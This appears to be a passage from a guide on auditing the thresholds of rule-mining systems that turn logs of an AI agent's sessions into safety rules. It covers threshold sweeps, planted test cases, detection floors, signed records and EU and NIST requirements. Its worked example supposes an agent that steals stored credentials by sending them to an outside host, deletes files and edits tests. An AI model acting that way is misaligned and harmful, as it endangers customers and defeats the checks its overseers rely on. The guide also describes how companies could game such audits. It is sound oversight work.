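*Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to checking how analytic choices affect results, observes that researchers can often defend their choices but seldom have a strong theoretical reason for them. The same is probably true of many thresholds. A threshold may reflect a computing limit, statistical caution or a judgment about harm, and the auditor can usually tell which by asking what would change it. If it reflects a computing limit, a faster computer should allow it to be relaxed. If it reflects statistical caution, it should change with the number of candidate patterns, and if it reflects a judgment about harm, it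 should change with the severity of the harm.

Suppose the company behind the example log gives these answers:

| Threshold | Company's reason | Kind of reason | Auditor's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum support of 50 | "Fewer cases could be a coincidence" | Statistical caution | For a search through 66 million patterns, this justifies a minimum of 4 |
| Minimum confidence of 10% | "Staff complained about blocks" | Judgment about harm | It treats a missed harm as 9 times as bad as a wrong block, but the company's own ratios are 5 for ordinary harms and 50,000 for credential theft |
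| At most four conditions per rule | "The search took too long" | Computing limit | The company should time it again on current computers |
| One label for all harms | "The form came that way" | None | The miner can't take severity into account |

The answer about minimum support gives a sound reason, so it is easy to miss that the reason supports a much lower number. Liu's defence of a 70% minimum confidence has a similar gap. Liu calls the thresholds "not arbitrary", but the failure of the earlier 90% setting doesn't explain why 70% is better than 60% or 80%, or why a rule needs 8 cases.

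### Sweeping the thresholds

A threshold sweep repeats the mining at many settings to find out which results depend on the setting. Psychologists use a broader version called multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, running the same statistical test on every data set that reasonable choices could produce from the raw data.

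They applied it to research that had linked women's religiosity to fertility, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. Preparing the data involved five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. The first experiment, with 275 women, allowed 120 consistent combinations of these choices. Only 7 combinations, including the one used in the published analysis, gave a statistically significant result.

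The method can also show which choice matters. In the second experiment, the result for views on social issues was almost always significant when Steegen and colleagues counted women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, and almost never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship. They recommended writing a clearer question. A safety team whose rules depend on how reviewers label borderline sessions should likewise improve its labelling instructions before it argues about thresholds.

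Steegen and colleagues add that fixing the analysis in advance doesn't replace a sweep, since making an arbitrary choice early doesn't make it less arbitrary. They recommend disclosing how the result varies even if only one choice was arbitrary.

For the example log, the auditor tries every minimum support from 1 to 200 at four levels of minimum confidence. The table gives the rules that survive and, in brackets, the total cost in units of harm:

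| Minimum confidence | Minimum support 1–6 | Minimum support 7–90 | Minimum support 91–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three (1,326) | File deletion, test editing (61,326) | File deletion (60,434) |
| 10% | File deletion, credentials (434) | File deletion (60,434) | File deletion (60,434) |
| 20% | Credentials (394) | None (60,394) | None (60,394) |
| 70% | Credentials (394) | None (60,394) | None (60,394) |

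The credential rule disappears when minimum support rises from 6 to 7, and the total cost increases by 60,000 units at every confidence threshold. Someone who tested only support values near the current setting, such as 40 and 60, would see no change and might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

An auditor should not score rules by the share of settings they survive, because that share depends on which settings the auditor tries. The credential rule survives 6 of the 200 support settings, or 3%. If the auditor had instead tried 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, the rule would have survived 3 of 8, or 38%. Steegen and colleagues set no pass mark for their method. For each rule, an auditor should report the setting at which it disappears and the harm it covers.

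For association rules, the support sweep takes only one run, at the lowest setting, because any rule that passes a higher minimum also passes a lower one. Systems such as AutoSpec need a new run for each setting, since whether they accept a rule depends on the rules they already have.

When there are too many combinations to run, a sample may be enough. Simson and colleagues trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of nine choices, including whether to drop the smallest racial groups from the training data and where to set the cutoff. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two racial groups in how often the model caught real cases or raised false alarms. Across the combinations, this gap ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range. A random 1% of the combinations identified the most influential choices almost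 perfectly but ranked the minor ones poorly. A safety auditor who samples should therefore measure the total harm that each rule set leaves unguarded, because a choice that affects only six sessions will look minor if every session counts equally.

Testing more settings doesn't always improve an audit, because too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects (*Agentic Path Maps*, 2026). The sweep of the example log covers 800 settings but produces only six different rule sets, so the auditor can report those six.

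Failed runs also belong in the report. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a multiverse analysis of text-classification methods in which one language model failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable settings. Such failures were much more common than the published literature suggests. In safety mining, a failed run that returns no rules could be mistaken for evidence that the log contains no dangers.

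### Reviewing discarded dangers

An auditor doesn't need to read every candidate that a miner discards, which companies may object is too much for anyone to review. If each harmful session in the example log met 20 conditions, rules with up to four conditions would give as many as 2.5 million candidates. It is easier to start with the harmful sessions that no active rule covers, because there can't be more than 400 of those.

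With the company's current thresholds, only the file-deletion rule is active, which leaves 100 harmful sessions uncovered. The auditor sorts these sessions by severity, which puts the six credential thefts first, and reads those six in an hour. The auditor then identifies the conditions the six share and counts the other sessions that meet them, of which there are only two. Sorting the discarded patterns by support would have put test editing first.

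The four harmful sessions that match no pattern deserve attention too, because they may reveal a condition that the company should start recording.

If the log contains no severity scores, reviewers can score just these 100 sessions. Rough categories such as "minor", "serious" and "disastrous" are usually enough, because the credential rule is worth enforcing under almost any realistic estimate of the harms.

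Harmful sessions labelled harmless are a more serious problem. If the auditor reads 300 random sessions labelled harmless and finds no mistakes, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of such sessions could still be harmful. That is about 2,000 sessions, five times as many as are labelled harmful in the log. The auditor would make better use of the same 50 hours by reading sessions that combine sensitive actions in unusual ways, and those that match security alerts or customer complaints. If many of the confirmed incidents lack a harmful label, the company needs to fix its labels before it can justify any threshold.

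### Planting dangerous cases

The settings alone don't show how many dangerous sessions it takes to produce a rule, because reviewers may overlook some of these sessions and the software may not record the relevant actions. To find out, the auditor can add artificial sessions to a copy of the log and run that copy through the whole process, including labelling. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are artificial.

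Suppose the auditor invents a danger that isn't in the log, such as an agent that turns off backups and then deletes a database. If reviewers recognise 70% of these sessions as harmful, the chance of getting a rule is:

| Planted sessions | Expected number labelled harmful | Chance of a rule at minimum support 50 | Chance of a rule at minimum support 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 7 | 0% | 95% |
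| 20 | 14 | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 35 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |
| 80 | 56 | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 200 | 140 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A stated minimum of 50 requires about 80 real cases in practice. Reviewers need to label only the largest set, because the auditor can draw the smaller ones from it.

A process could pass this test by making a rule out of everything. The auditor should also plant harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as uploads to the company's own backup server, and check that they don't produce rules.

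People base planted cases on dangers they already know, which is the main weakness of these tests. It helps if someone outside the rule team writes the cases, using incidents from other companies and combinations of actions that are each common. A stronger test is to hide a known danger. If the company has set a special low minimum for reading credentials, the auditor can remove it and see whether the process still finds the thefts. At a general minimum of 50 it wouldn't, so the company would probably also miss a similar danger that nobody had thought to list. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a process that catches familiar dangers may miss unfamiliar ones.

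### The lowest detectable rate

"We found no other dangers" means little unless the company also states how common a danger must be for its process to find it. The auditor can calculate this from the size of the log, the minimum support and the share of harmful sessions that reviewers recognise. The table gives the lowest rate at which a harm has a 95% chance of reaching minimum support in a log of 200,000 sessions:

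| Minimum support | Labelled cases expected at that rate | Rate per million if reviewers recognise every case | Rate per million if they recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 46 | 65 |
| 50 | 62 | 311 | 444 |
| 200 | 224 | 1,119 | 1,599 |

The expected number is higher than the minimum because the number of cases in any one log varies by chance. These are best-case figures, since a pattern that reaches minimum support can still fall below the confidence threshold.

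Credential theft occurs in about 30 sessions per million, so even a minimum of 5 wouldn't catch it reliably. If that is the true rate, 29% of logs this size would contain four thefts or fewer. The company's log happened to contain six.

The same calculation can show that a log is too small for the company's safety limit. If the company considers more than 10 thefts per million sessions unacceptable, no minimum support is low enough, because even a minimum of 1 detects only rates above 15 per million. The company would need about 300,000 perfectly labeled sessions.

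The company should give this figure to someone outside the company before the test, as OpenAI did when it registered a detection floor for its audit of ChatGPT conversations. A private record is weaker evidence that the figure was set beforehand. Liu fixed nine predictions before analysing the results but didn't register them, and so gives them no more weight than predictions made afterwards.

### Responsibility and the signed record

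The auditor should get the name of the person who approved each threshold, so that someone can be asked to explain or change it. The record should also state who suffers the harms that the rules miss. Some industries set stricter limits where the people at risk are vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues cite US oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons. A company might likewise set stricter thresholds for agents that can reach its customers' data.

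Thresholds need a review after a severe harm that no rule blocked, a new model or tool, or a large change in the number of sessions. A yearly review isn't enough by itself, because at a million sessions a day the agent would commit about 11,000 credential thefts between reviews.

For the example log, the auditor might sign this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and log | AI agent on company computers; 200,000 sessions, 400 labelled harmful |
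| Thresholds in force | Minimum support 50, minimum confidence 10%, at most four conditions per rule, one label for all harms |
| Reasons | Statistical caution justifies a minimum support of 4, not 50. The minimum confidence doesn't match the company's own estimates of harm. |
| Sweep of minimum support from 1 to 200 | The credential rule disappears at 7. The file-deletion rule survives throughout. |
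| Most severe discarded danger | Reading stored credentials, then contacting an outside host: 6 thefts in 8 sessions, 60,000 of 60,394 units of harm |
| Planted cases | 5, 10, 20 and 50 cases produced no rule; 80 and 200 did. Reviewers recognised 70%. |
| Lowest detectable rate | 444 per million sessions; credential theft occurs in about 30 |
| Responsibility | The head of engineering (name, date) approved the thresholds. Customers whose credentials the agent can read bear much of the missed harm. |
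| Next review | After any severe harm that no rule blocked, any new model or tool, or six months |
| Finding | The company has not justified a minimum support of 50 for severe harms. It should enforce the credential rule now and exempt credential theft from the minimum. |
| Signature | Auditor's name and date |

### Owners who tune to the audit

A company that knows how an audit works can prepare for it. Simson and colleagues show how much a fairness score can depend on the evaluation method. They evaluated each of their models in 28 ways without changing the model, for example by merging all minority groups or testing only people from one county. For 95% of the models, measured unfairness varied by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model had the worst possible score under their main method and a perfect score under another. Tiny groups probably explain part of this variation, since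 the measure takes the largest gap between any two groups and the smallest group made up only 0.01% of the training data. But a company could exploit the variation whatever its cause.

A company could make its mined safety rules look better in an audit by choosing a convenient period of the log, sweeping only a narrow range of thresholds, or adding a special rule for each planted case. The best protection is for the company to fix its thresholds and give the auditor a copy before the auditor chooses the range of the sweep and writes the planted cases. The auditor should write new cases for every audit, so that the company can't prepare by using the old ones, and report every run, including those that don't support the conclusion.

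AI makes both auditing and cheating easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes how AI analysts built on different models, or told to take different methodological perspectives, reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data. An auditor could have several of them mine the raw log independently, then investigate where their rules differ. But *Agentic Path Maps* warns that people could also use AI to generate many analyses and pick the result they want. An auditor should therefore ask how many analyses a company ran, not just look at the one it presents.

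A company could also alter the log. One defence is a hash chain, in which each record contains a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing an old record breaks the chain. Liu tested this by changing one reward value in a copy of a log with 100,000 decisions, and the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. The auditor needs an early copy of the codes, because someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them. Liu also points out that a hash chain can't show that the software recorded the sessions accurately in the first place. The auditor can partly check this by comparing the log with outside records, such as those of the company's network provider.

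### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention minimum support or confidence, but some of its requirements for high-risk systems would probably cover them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the EU has postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The agent in the example log probably wouldn't count as high-risk unless the company used it for something like screening job applicants.

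For systems that do count, the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text on risk management. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. A provider therefore can't rely on a good average if credential theft remains unguarded. However, a theft that harmed only the company's finances might not count as one of these risks.

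Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These are standards for the finished system, not settings for the miner. A provider could meet the requirement by testing against a maximum theft rate, but the article doesn't give a number.

The documentation rules come closest to covering a mining threshold. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers must describe their key design choices and the reasons for them, the relevance of the different parameters, any trade-offs, and how they labelled the data. They must also keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If a system's safety depends on mined rules, minimum support is hard to leave out of this description. But the list doesn't include a threshold sweep or a record of discarded rules, so a provider could document a minimum support of 50 without revealing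 which rules that threshold removed.

The Act's record-keeping rule is less useful for this purpose. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs would preserve sessions for an auditor to mine, but not the miner's settings. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify exactly what data to record, and suggests tracking experiments and data versions. A provider that tracked both could reconstruct an old mining run.

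The main general guidance in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and isn't specific to any industry. Koessler and colleagues note that it recommends setting "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how to do so. The framework doesn't require a company to justify a mining threshold, but a company could use an audit like this one to follow that recommendation.

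NIST is revising the framework and has drafted two related documents. One, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests, which could include planted cases. The other, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), offers templates for public documentation. Public comments on both closed in autumn 2026.
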